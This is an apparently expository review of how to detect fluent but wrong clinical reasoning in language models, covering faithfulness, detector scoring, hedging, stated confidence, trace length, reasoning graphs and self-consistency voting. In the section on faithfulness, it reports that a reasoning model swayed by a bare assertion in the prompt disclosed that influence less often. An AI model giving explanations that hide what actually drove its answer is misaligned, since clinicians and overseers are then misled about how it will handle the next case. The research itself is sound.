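# Detecting fluent but wrong clinical reasoning in language models, and the limits of self-consistency checks

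## What counts as wrong clinical reasoning, and how a detector is scored

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a question. When doctors, students and patients ask medical questions, a model usually gives reasons with its answer, such as which symptoms point to a disease, which alternatives are less likely and what test should come next. Those reasons can be wrong even when the prose is clear and confident. Researchers study how to recognise such explanations, and how far the model's own text is enough to do so. One popular method, the self-consistency check, puts the same question to a model several times and treats agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right. This check can miss errors because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

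An explanation here means the reasoning a model writes with its answer, including any step-by-step trace visible to the reader. A vignette is a short written patient case that researchers use to test decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

### How a model comes to write a wrong explanation

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model produces both its answer and its explanation this way. The explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first, because the model then computes the answer from text that includes the explanation. Nothing in the procedure compares a sentence with the medical facts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026)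 points out that the model also has no separate record of its own workings to consult when it explains itself.

Training makes the text convincing. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute this to the huge body of human writing that models learn from and to later training on people's ratings of their replies. Those raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training can reward a model for sounding sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests are also graded in a way that rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. On a question with five options, a blind guess earns a fifth of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

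The resulting errors can be small. *From Small to Large* (2026) prints two explanations of the same exam question, one from a smaller Qwen model and one from a larger one. They match in length, form and confident tone but differ on a single anatomical fact, which decides the answer. Other errors are visible to most readers. In *CURE-MED*, Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a Spanish vignette of a patient with two days of blocked nose and mild cough, no fever and no trouble breathing. The model wrote that the absence of fever might mean the illness was not viral, and diagnosed an early lung infection.

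A model can also have the relevant fact but fail to apply it. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) pairs reasoning problems about clinical trials and treatments with direct tests of the knowledge each problem requires. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a dose of metformin that is dangerous for her. The model must judge whether the dose is contraindicated in the direct test, and whether she can expect to benefit in the reasoning problem. Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.918 on the direct tests and 0.25 on the reasoning problems. The problems came from a few templates designed to expose this gap, with ten examples for each of four tasks, so 0.25 does not estimate accuracy on ordinary medical questions.

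### Four combinations of answer and explanation

In an invented vignette, a 24-year-old woman has had pain low on the right side of her abdomen for ten hours. It came on quickly, and she has vomited twice. Her temperature is 37.8 °C and a pregnancy test is negative. A surgeon later operates and finds an inflamed appendix, so the right answer is appendicitis. A model that sees only the facts known before the operation could write any of the following.

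| Answer | Explanation | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Appendicitis is the likeliest cause. The site of the pain, the vomiting and the slight fever fit it. The negative test makes an ectopic pregnancy very unlikely. An ultrasound should look for a twisted ovary. |
| Right | Flawed | This is appendicitis. The negative pregnancy test rules out every gynaecological cause, which leaves the appendix. |
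| Wrong | Sound | A twisted ovary is the diagnosis to act on. Rapid one-sided pain with vomiting fits it, a slight fever does not exclude it, and delay could cost her the ovary. Appendicitis is almost as likely, and an urgent ultrasound should help to decide. |
| Wrong | Flawed | This is gastroenteritis. Vomiting points to the stomach, and a temperature below 38 °C excludes appendicitis. She can go home. |

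Both replies that name appendicitis match the answer key, but one relies on a false rule, because a negative pregnancy test has no bearing on whether an ovary has twisted. A model that applied the same rule to a patient with a twisted ovary would miss an emergency. By contrast, a reasonable doctor could have written the reply about the twisted ovary, even though the operation proved it wrong.

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) define a reasoning step as valid if it is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. They do not require strict logic because clinical reasoning deals mostly in probabilities, so a sound explanation can end in a wrong answer. They score factual accuracy separately from validity, coherence and completeness, and hold that a right answer with invalid reasoning should score poorly. They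 have yet to test whether different raters would give the same scores.

Completeness should be a separate criterion, because an omission leaves no false sentence for a reader to catch. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) treats every disease a model proposes as a set of obligations: check the key evidence, rule out similar diseases, address contradictory findings, and justify closing the case. A model can skip several of these and still name the right disease. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that about 90% of the reasoning steps in most leading models' medical explanations agree with established knowledge, while completeness scores are generally between 70% and 80%.

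Whether a model's answer is right doesn't reliably show whether its explanation is sound. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, examined 100 explanations by GPT-4 and found false logic in 65% of those with a wrong answer and 18% of those with a right one. False logic was more common with wrong answers, but reviewers found none in about a third of them. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested the version of GPT-4 that reads images on 207 image-based diagnostic puzzles. It chose the right option in 81.6% of them, but physicians found a flaw in 35.5% of the explanations for those right choices, mostly in the description of the image. Both studies tested models from 2023, so these rates are out of date.

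*Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports about 95% accuracy in diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis, with 68% of the reasoning incorrect. These figures are weak evidence. Specialists rated the reasoning for only ten patients, and 85% of the patients in the whole dataset had the disease, so a program that always answered "rheumatoid arthritis" would have been 85% accurate.

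Newer models still give right answers that their reasoning cannot account for. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without them. GPT-5 still chose the right option 37.7% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Anything it writes about a missing image is invented, even when its answer is right. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on each stage of 29 clinical vignettes. The models failed least often on the final diagnosis. On the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases a doctor should consider before settling on one, they often failed more than 80% of the time. The scoring was strict, since a list earned credit only if it had every correct item and no incorrect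 one, and the researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off. Even so, scoring only the final diagnosis would have missed the gap between the stages.

Models that reach the same correct diagnosis can still explain it differently. *MedGuideX* (2026), a paper about a model of the same name, reports a blinded comparison of that model with GPT-5 on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. Two physicians judged MedGuideX's reasoning more complete in 36 comparisons and GPT-5's in 3. The selection of cases favoured MedGuideX, so the size of the margin means little, but the finding that the explanations differed does not depend on it.

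*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a model's final answer is a fair guide to its reasoning. The study tested ten leading models of October 2025 on real cases from a South African hospital. Scores for diagnosis and for reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the same panel of three language models gave both scores and had the experts' diagnosis, so it may have marked down the reasoning because the diagnosis was wrong. A correlation over a whole set of cases also allows many individual exceptions, which matter to a clinician dealing with one case at a time.

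### Correct, plausible and faithful

People use "good explanation" to mean at least three things. An explanation is medically correct if its claims agree with medical knowledge and the facts of the case, and its steps are defensible. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding", and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the model that wrote it.

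The vignette shows that an explanation's faithfulness is separate from its medical correctness. If the model that diagnosed gastroenteritis really did dismiss appendicitis because of the temperature, its explanation is faithful but medically wrong. Now suppose the prompt had also included the remark "her doctor thinks it is appendicitis", and this remark determined the answer. If the model then gave the sound explanation from the top row of the table without mentioning the remark, every sentence would be correct and plausible, but the explanation as a whole would be unfaithful. This happens in practice. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared how fabricated evidence and a bare assertion of a wrong answer mislead a reasoning model. The bare assertion influenced the answers more, and the model disclosed it less.

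Plausibility depends on who is reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay person where a doctor sees a mistake, so a plausibility rating means little unless we know the rater's expertise. Plausibility also depends on how much of the text the reader considers at once. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how, after an early mistake in a medical reasoning trace, each later statement can look medically reasonable in isolation. Coherent, well-structured reasoning can also be wrong. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), 12.4% of the machine-generated reasoning chains scored well on coherence and structure but reached a wrong answer. These chains had a hallucination ratio, a measure of fabricated content, of 0.425, compared with 0.029 in the best group.

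A detector of wrong clinical reasoning is meant to test whether the reasoning is correct. Plausibility hides errors from the reader. Faithfulness also matters, because if the stated reasons did not determine the answer, checking them reveals little about how the model will handle the next patient's case.

### What "from the text alone" includes

Text-only evidence comes in three levels. The first is a single answer with its explanation, which is what a user ordinarily sees. The second is many outputs from the same model, which an investigator gets by repeating the question or changing details of the vignette. Repetition allows measures such as semantic entropy, which records how widely the samples vary in meaning. The third adds a reader, either another model or a person, who judges what the first model wrote.

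That reader's knowledge of medicine adds to the evidence on the page. But the reader, like anyone working with one output or many, does not open the patient's record, search the medical literature or inspect the model's internal numerical states. In the vignette, a surgeon who reads the gastroenteritis reply can object at once that a temperature of 37.8 °C does not exclude appendicitis, but no surgeon could tell from the reply about the twisted ovary that the appendix was inflamed, because finding that out took an operation.

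### How to score a detector

To score a detector, someone must first decide which outputs were wrong. This reference standard may be an answer key or experts' verdicts on the explanations, and the choice changes the result. On the picture puzzles of Jin and colleagues, a detector that flagged exactly the explanations physicians judged flawed would be perfect by the physicians' standard. Scored against the answer key, it would raise a false alarm on 35.5% of the right answers. Experts also disagree with each other. When further physicians rated some of those explanations, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) ranged from 0.47 for image descriptions to 0.70 for step-by-step reasoning.

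A detector that either flags an output or lets it pass can be scored against a reference standard with two rates. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Papers differ on what they count as a "positive", which can mislead a reader who compares them. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* scores an automated judge against experts and reports an average precision of 0.849 and recall of 0.839. In that paper, a false positive is reasoning that the judge rated too highly, which would be a miss for a detector meant to flag errors. In one case, the judge credited a tentative idea that the model later rejected.

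Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the user picks a threshold above which to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more wrong answers and raises more false alarms. AUROC sums up performance over all thresholds: it is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, with a tie counting half. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves.)

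AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores, while calibration depends on their values. If a well-calibrated detector gives a group of answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are right. A detector that assigns 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is very poorly calibrated. One that assigns 90% to every answer, in a set where 90% are right, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are right.

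None of these figures gives a clinician the chance that a flagged answer is actually wrong. That depends also on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If *p* is the share of wrong answers, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of flagged answers that are wrong = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 answers from each of three models.

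| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |

The detector has the same AUROC in every row, but while its flags are credible for the weakest model, more than nine in ten are false alarms for the strongest. A clinician who has checked a dozen of those flags and found no errors may well stop checking.

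In real data too, the share of flags that fall on wrong answers depends on how often the model is right. If false logic in the explanations that Savage and colleagues examined is used as a flag for wrong answers, it has a sensitivity of 65% and a false alarm rate of 18%. GPT-4 answered about 78% of their exam-style questions correctly when they prompted it to work through a differential diagnosis. At that accuracy, about half of all flags would fall on wrong answers. If the model were right 95% of the time and the two rates stayed the same, only about one in six flags would.

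## What a single explanation reveals

Besides the medical content of a single reply, a reader can consider how tentative the wording is, any confidence level the model states, and how long and well organized the reasoning is. A program can measure all of these without any medical knowledge. Each has separated right answers from wrong ones in at least one test, but none has done so reliably across models and types of question.

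### Hedging and tone

The best clinical evidence on wording comes from Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. They built an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis with its reasoning. They ran it with the model GLM-4.5-Air on 551 cases drawn from hospital records and scored how much each reasoning trace hedged. Wrong diagnoses came with more hedging, and the score had an AUROC of 0.792. The density of clinical terms, which can impress a lay reader, was no help. Its AUROC was 0.426, and it was if anything slightly higher in the wrong traces.

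Each score used five runs per case, so a single trace would probably give a weaker signal. The reference standard also had faults. Physicians reviewed 181 of the cases blind, and in 4.4% of them they accepted the agent's diagnosis but not the hospital's label. That is a large share compared with the 9.4% of all 551 diagnoses that counted as wrong. In one case the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflamed fatty tag on the bowel, in agreement with the radiology report. The hospital's coding system had no code for the condition, so the hospital recorded it as diverticulitis.

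Hedges are also hard to interpret outside the setting where someone has measured them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined phrases such as "it is likely that" in the replies of 13 models on 11 general datasets. For each hedged sentence, they sampled the model again and measured the share of new replies that did not contradict it. They then averaged these shares to give each phrase a confidence level. For GPT-5, a phrase's level was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on a different dataset.

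Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. They compared the phrases with the model's self-consistency, so their study does not measure how well hedges predict errors. But it suggests that a hedging threshold set on exam questions might fail on, say, discharge letters.

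### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model to rate its confidence in an answer as a percentage. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models. The test used 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. Their mean confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

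The paper reports GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points as the largest, although its own table gives Llama-3-70B a gap of 5.9. Both gaps are small compared with the variation within each group of answers, which for GPT-4o had a standard deviation of about 15 points. If GPT-4o's scores followed a bell curve, its gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60. Qwen2-7B was more confident when it was wrong. Comparing confidence between models would also have misled a user, because the weaker models tended to report higher confidence. Qwen2-7B answered 46% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of about 76%, while GPT-4o answered 74% correctly with a mean of 63%.

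Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but some newer ones do no better. *CardioLens* (2026) tested models that diagnose heart disease from MRI scans and can request further images. These models were as confident in their wrong diagnoses as in their right ones.

| Model | Source | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Omar and colleagues | 64.4% | 59.0% |
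| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Omar and colleagues | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | Omar and colleagues | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | Omar and colleagues | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | *CardioLens* | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | *CardioLens* | 97.3% | 97.5% |

Gemma's mean confidence rose from 78% to 90% as it received more images. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a diagnostic chatbot with real patients in a primary care clinic. The model's confidence also rose during the conversations but had no association with the accuracy of its diagnoses. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5 (−0.09) and Gemini 2.5 (−0.07).

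*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite. On 108 questions, the confidence of the small model GPT-4.1-nano predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.876. But the model got 93.5% of the questions right, so the figure rests on only seven errors. The researchers also varied how much evidence each case contained, and a model may simply report less confidence when there is less evidence. That would be useful, but it would not expose an error in a case with plenty of evidence.

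Newer models are better calibrated, but how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy still depends on the model and the specialty. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, 2,000 questions each across 20 specialties. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence. The error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. It also varied about threefold between specialties, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

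Yet a constant confidence score would have had a lower calibration error than GPT-5's own scores. GPT-5 was right on 91.1% of the questions, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points between specialties, and its calibration error averaged 0.063. Attaching "91%" to every answer would have given an average error of no more than about 0.043.

### Length and verbal habits

Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave 100 questions from MedQA, a bank of medical exam questions, to DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace. The traces averaged 3,648 characters for its 93 right answers and 8,118 for its seven wrong ones. The researchers propose a practical threshold of 5,000 characters, with more confidence in answers whose traces are shorter.

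Seven errors are too few to set a threshold, and this one comes from the same questions it appears to sort well. It could also flag more right answers than wrong ones. If the lengths of the right answers followed a bell curve with the spread that Moëll and colleagues report, about 24 of the 93 would exceed 5,000 characters.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, found the same general pattern: models tend to write more on questions they get wrong. One exception is the medical model in *MedReflect* (2025), which was trained to correct its own reasoning. Its right and wrong answers to MedQA questions had almost the same average length, and on a set of specialist genetics questions its right answers were longer, at 905 tokens against 762 for wrong ones.

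Part of the reason is that length reflects how hard a question is. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) sorted the outputs of four models, including GPT-4o, into ten groups by reasoning length. Scores fell as the reasoning grew longer. But the models also did worse on those items when they answered without writing any reasoning, so the items must have been harder. A long trace may therefore mark a case that deserves a second look even if its reasoning is sound, while a check based on length would miss an easy-looking case that the model gets wrong in a few lines.

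Difficulty does not fully explain why longer reasoning traces are more often wrong. In the same study, the scores with reasoning fell further behind the scores without it as the traces lengthened. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared several traces for the same mathematics or science question, which holds difficulty constant, and found that the shorter ones were more often right. In medicine, *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* tracked machine-generated reasoning step by step. The hallucination ratio was 0.113 at the fourth step, 0.156 at the fifth and 0.392 beyond the sixth. This rise is consistent with errors accumulating, but harder cases may also have needed more steps.

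In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) counted the tokens in each trace, the questions the model asked itself, and the uses of "Wait", a word reasoning models often use to begin a change of course. They combined these counts in a simple regression, which they fitted to 40% of their exam questions using the answer key and tested on the rest. On six common specialties, the AUROC was 0.793 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1, and 0.769 for another reasoning model, s1.1-32B. Semantic entropy, which required ten samples per question, reached 0.837 and 0.861, respectively.

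This is a good result for a method that needs only one output and no medical knowledge. However, in the regressions, more frequent use of "Wait" was associated with a lower chance of a right answer for DeepSeek and a higher chance for s1.1, so anyone applying the method to a new model would have to collect answers of known correctness and fit the regression again. On less common specialties, the method still worked for DeepSeek but brought little improvement for s1.1. It also requires the full trace, which OpenAI hid from users of its reasoning models o1 and o3.

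### The structure of the reasoning

Two traces of equal length can be organised very differently. One might list findings that support a favourite diagnosis, while the other weighs each finding against several alternatives. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) presents a way to turn this organisation into data.

Patel tested five models on 50 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are published discussions of difficult cases with a known final diagnosis. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received three prompts per case. The first asked for possible diagnoses with probabilities. The second told the model to argue against its leading diagnosis and then revise its answer. The third asked it to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis and decide whether to defend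 or change it. This produced 750 traces.

GPT-5.4 then converted each trace into a graph, a network of nodes joined by links. A node can be a clinical finding, a diagnosis, a general descriptor such as "acute-onset", a finding that distinguishes between diagnoses, or a piece of cited evidence. A link shows that a finding supports a diagnosis, counts against it, distinguishes it from another or triggers a reconsideration. Three other types of link show whether the reconsideration raised, lowered or did not change the model's confidence in a diagnosis. In one trace, the model first gave idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, a probability of 60%. Nodules and enlarged lymph nodes counted against it, so the graph links those findings to a reconsideration, and the reconsideration to sarcoidosis, which ended at 65%.

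The average graph had 47 nodes and 59 links. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against their traces and judged 98.4% of the links correct. The extraction prompt included the right diagnosis, which nobody would have when checking a new case, but graphs extracted without the diagnosis were much the same.

Patel compared graphs using a similarity score between 0 and 1. Recurring patterns of links make up 35% of the weight and shared diagnoses 30%. Shared findings, shared descriptors and the proportion of distinguishing links make up the rest. Patel then scored pairs of models that had worked on the same case and were either both right or both wrong. The mean similarity was 0.488 for the 738 pairs that were both right and 0.484 for the 374 that were both wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.25).

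By this measure, two models that reach the right diagnosis do not reason more alike than two that miss it. The comparison can't show whether right and wrong reasoning differ in structure, because no pair included both a right trace and a wrong one. If every right trace had one shape and every wrong trace had another, the average similarity would be 1 in both groups, and a detector could still tell them apart perfectly.

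The score could also miss a large difference in clinical content. Graphs whose labels Patel had shuffled at random still scored 0.466. When Patel compared graphs from different cases, about 89% of the score came from the patterns of links and the proportion of distinguishing links, which hardly vary from graph to graph. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3%.

Structure does help predict errors in other fields. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found that, on mathematics and science questions, the share of steps on branches the model later abandoned predicted correctness better than length did. When the researchers cut the abandoned branch out of wrong traces, the models reached the right answer substantially more often. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that graphs of how steps depend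 on each other also predict correctness better than length does.

Patel has released the clinical graphs, so other researchers could train a classifier on some of them and measure its AUROC on the rest. They would have to allow for the effect of the prompt, because asking for structured reflection increased the weighing of diagnoses against each other by about a third. A detector could otherwise end up recognising the prompt.

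### Errors on the page and errors that need outside knowledge

Hedging, confidence, length and structure are indirect signs of error. A reader can also look for the error itself, and some errors can be found without medical training by checking the explanation against the question. Testoni and Calixto print a trace in which DeepSeek-R1-70B has to choose the heart murmur that a young man with ripping chest pain is likely to have. The model twice sets aside a diastolic murmur, one heard while the heart fills, on the mistaken grounds that none of the options is diastolic. The second option is "Mid-diastolic murmur at the left lower sternal border".

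An explanation can also contradict itself. Moëll and colleagues examined seven errors by DeepSeek R1, one of which concerned a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. In its trace, the model correctly identified the cause as a fault in the development of the pancreas, but then gave the letter of a different option as its answer. A user who saw only the letter would not have seen the contradiction.

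Arithmetic errors are equally visible in an explanation. Suppose it says that a child who weighs 12 kg needs 240 mg of a drug at 15 mg per kilogram. The correct product is 180 mg, and a program could check the multiplication. But no reader can determine from the explanation alone whether 15 mg per kilogram is a safe dose of that drug.

A false premise in a valid argument leaves no such trace. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) describes a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar attacks before and has no rash. Llama-3.3-70B identified the swelling as angioedema, wrote that epinephrine rapidly reduces such swelling, and chose epinephrine, a conclusion that follows from its premises.

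However, recurrent swelling after a minor blow suggests hereditary angioedema, in which the patient lacks a protein called C1-esterase inhibitor. Epinephrine has limited effect on this form, and the best of the listed treatments is fresh frozen plasma, which supplies the protein. The model's explanation included this fact about plasma but ruled it out as not a first-line emergency treatment. The explanation contradicts none of the clues in the vignette, so a reader has to know what those clues mean to notice the error.

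Most of DeepSeek R1's errors were of this kind. As Moëll and colleagues describe them, six of the seven, all except the baby's case, depended on a medical fact or priority that the question did not supply. A check for internal consistency alone would therefore have caught only one. For a patient with porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that causes blistering in sunlight, the model rejected the standard treatment of drawing blood because the patient's iron stores were normal. The treatment can work even when iron stores are normal, although the model's reason sounds plausible.

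Sometimes a reader needs the patient's own data, not more medical knowledge, to detect an error. *CardioLens* includes a case in which a coherent explanation accompanied findings that the heart scan contradicted. A cardiologist reading only the text could not have known that the findings were wrong.

Even a visible contradiction may need outside knowledge to resolve. DeepSeek R1 also wrongly gave hexokinase, an enzyme that processes glucose, a high maximum speed. Moëll and colleagues correct this error in one passage but describe hexokinase as "high-capacity" in another. Any careful reader can see the conflict, but it takes a biochemist or a textbook to decide which passage is right.

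## Sampling the model repeatedly and measuring disagreement

A model asked the same question several times may give different answers, which a user can compare without knowing any medicine. Self-consistency voting keeps the most common answer and discards the rest. Alternatively, a user can measure how much the answers disagree and distrust them when they vary widely. In recent tests on medical questions, voting has added little accuracy, and disagreement has been a weak to moderate predictor of errors.

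### From samples to a score

Replies differ only because tokens are picked at random, and a setting called temperature (*T*) controls how random the picks are. The software raises the model's probability for each token to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3. At a temperature of 1, it picks A 70% of the time. At 0.5 it picks A about 84% of the time, and at 0.2 about 99%. The model is the same in all three cases, so a high rate of agreement means little unless the temperature is known. Users cannot always set the temperature. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) sampled three of Anthropic's Claude models without any control over it.

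The next step is to group the answers. Multiple-choice answers can be grouped by letter. Free text is harder to group because models rarely word an answer the same way twice. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) put 100 consumer health questions to five small models ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Between 76% and 99% of the replies had distinct wording, depending on the model and dataset, but their average similarity in meaning was between 0.94 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical. A program that compared wording would have treated nearly every answer as uncertain.

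This kind of similarity score is too coarse to group clinical answers. It was also 0.84 to 0.85 for every model's replies when compared with the reference answers, although a separate judge model scored their correctness from 0.45 to 0.76.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. "She has a twisted ovary" and "the diagnosis is ovarian torsion" entail each other, so they go into the same group. "Perforated appendicitis" entails "appendicitis", but not the reverse, so these two go into separate groups.

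Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make the judgement. They gave it the question and two answers, asked whether the first answer entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither, and then asked again with the answers swapped. Their program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

Suppose that *M* samples fall into groups, with *n*ᵢ answers in group *i*, and let *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ / *M* be that group's share. Then

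self-agreement = the largest *p*ᵢ

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all groups. Voting returns the answer of the largest group. The entropy is zero if every sample means the same thing and reaches its maximum, ln *M*, if no two do. Its unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. This version needs only the model's text. Farquhar and colleagues also have a version that weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and the two performed about equally well.

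If we ask a model ten times to diagnose the 24-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, seven replies might name appendicitis, two a twisted ovary and one gastroenteritis. Self-agreement would then be 0.7. The entropy would be about 0.80 nats, with the three diagnoses contributing 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23.

| How ten samples split | Self-agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
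| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Entropy separates the three splits that share a self-agreement of 0.7, but the distinction may matter little in practice. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled the small open model Qwen3-8B eight times per question, in a system that looks up medical texts and tries again if the answers differ. On MedQA, the entropy of the first eight answers predicted errors in the system's final answers with an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.677 for self-agreement.

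How the replies are grouped can matter more than the entropy formula. If three of the seven replies had named perforated appendicitis and been counted separately, the split would be 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28. A surgeon might well want to know about that disagreement, but someone only deciding whether to send the patient to hospital would not. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem when a model sometimes answered with a year and sometimes with a full date. Their program counted these as different meanings, which made the entropy misleadingly high.

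Ten identical answers also don't prove that the model always answers that way. If it gives an answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree in about 35% of trials.

### The method's history, 2022 to 2024

Voting across repeated samples began as a way to improve answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 outputs per question, each with step-by-step reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same correct answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree with each other.

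This assumption suits arithmetic, where a slip can produce almost any number. It is weaker for questions with two or four options, where wrong answers often have to be the same. Ding's results with GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions fit this explanation. The rank correlation between self-agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, and from 0.20 to 0.38 on four-option science questions.

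Wang, Wei and colleagues could apply voting only to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues removed this restriction by grouping free-text answers by meaning. They used the spread of answers across these groups, called semantic entropy, to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For instance, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on might name the correct mutant protein in one sample and a close relative of it in the next. The researchers tested six open models on five datasets covering trivia, biomedicine and simple mathematics, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on wording.

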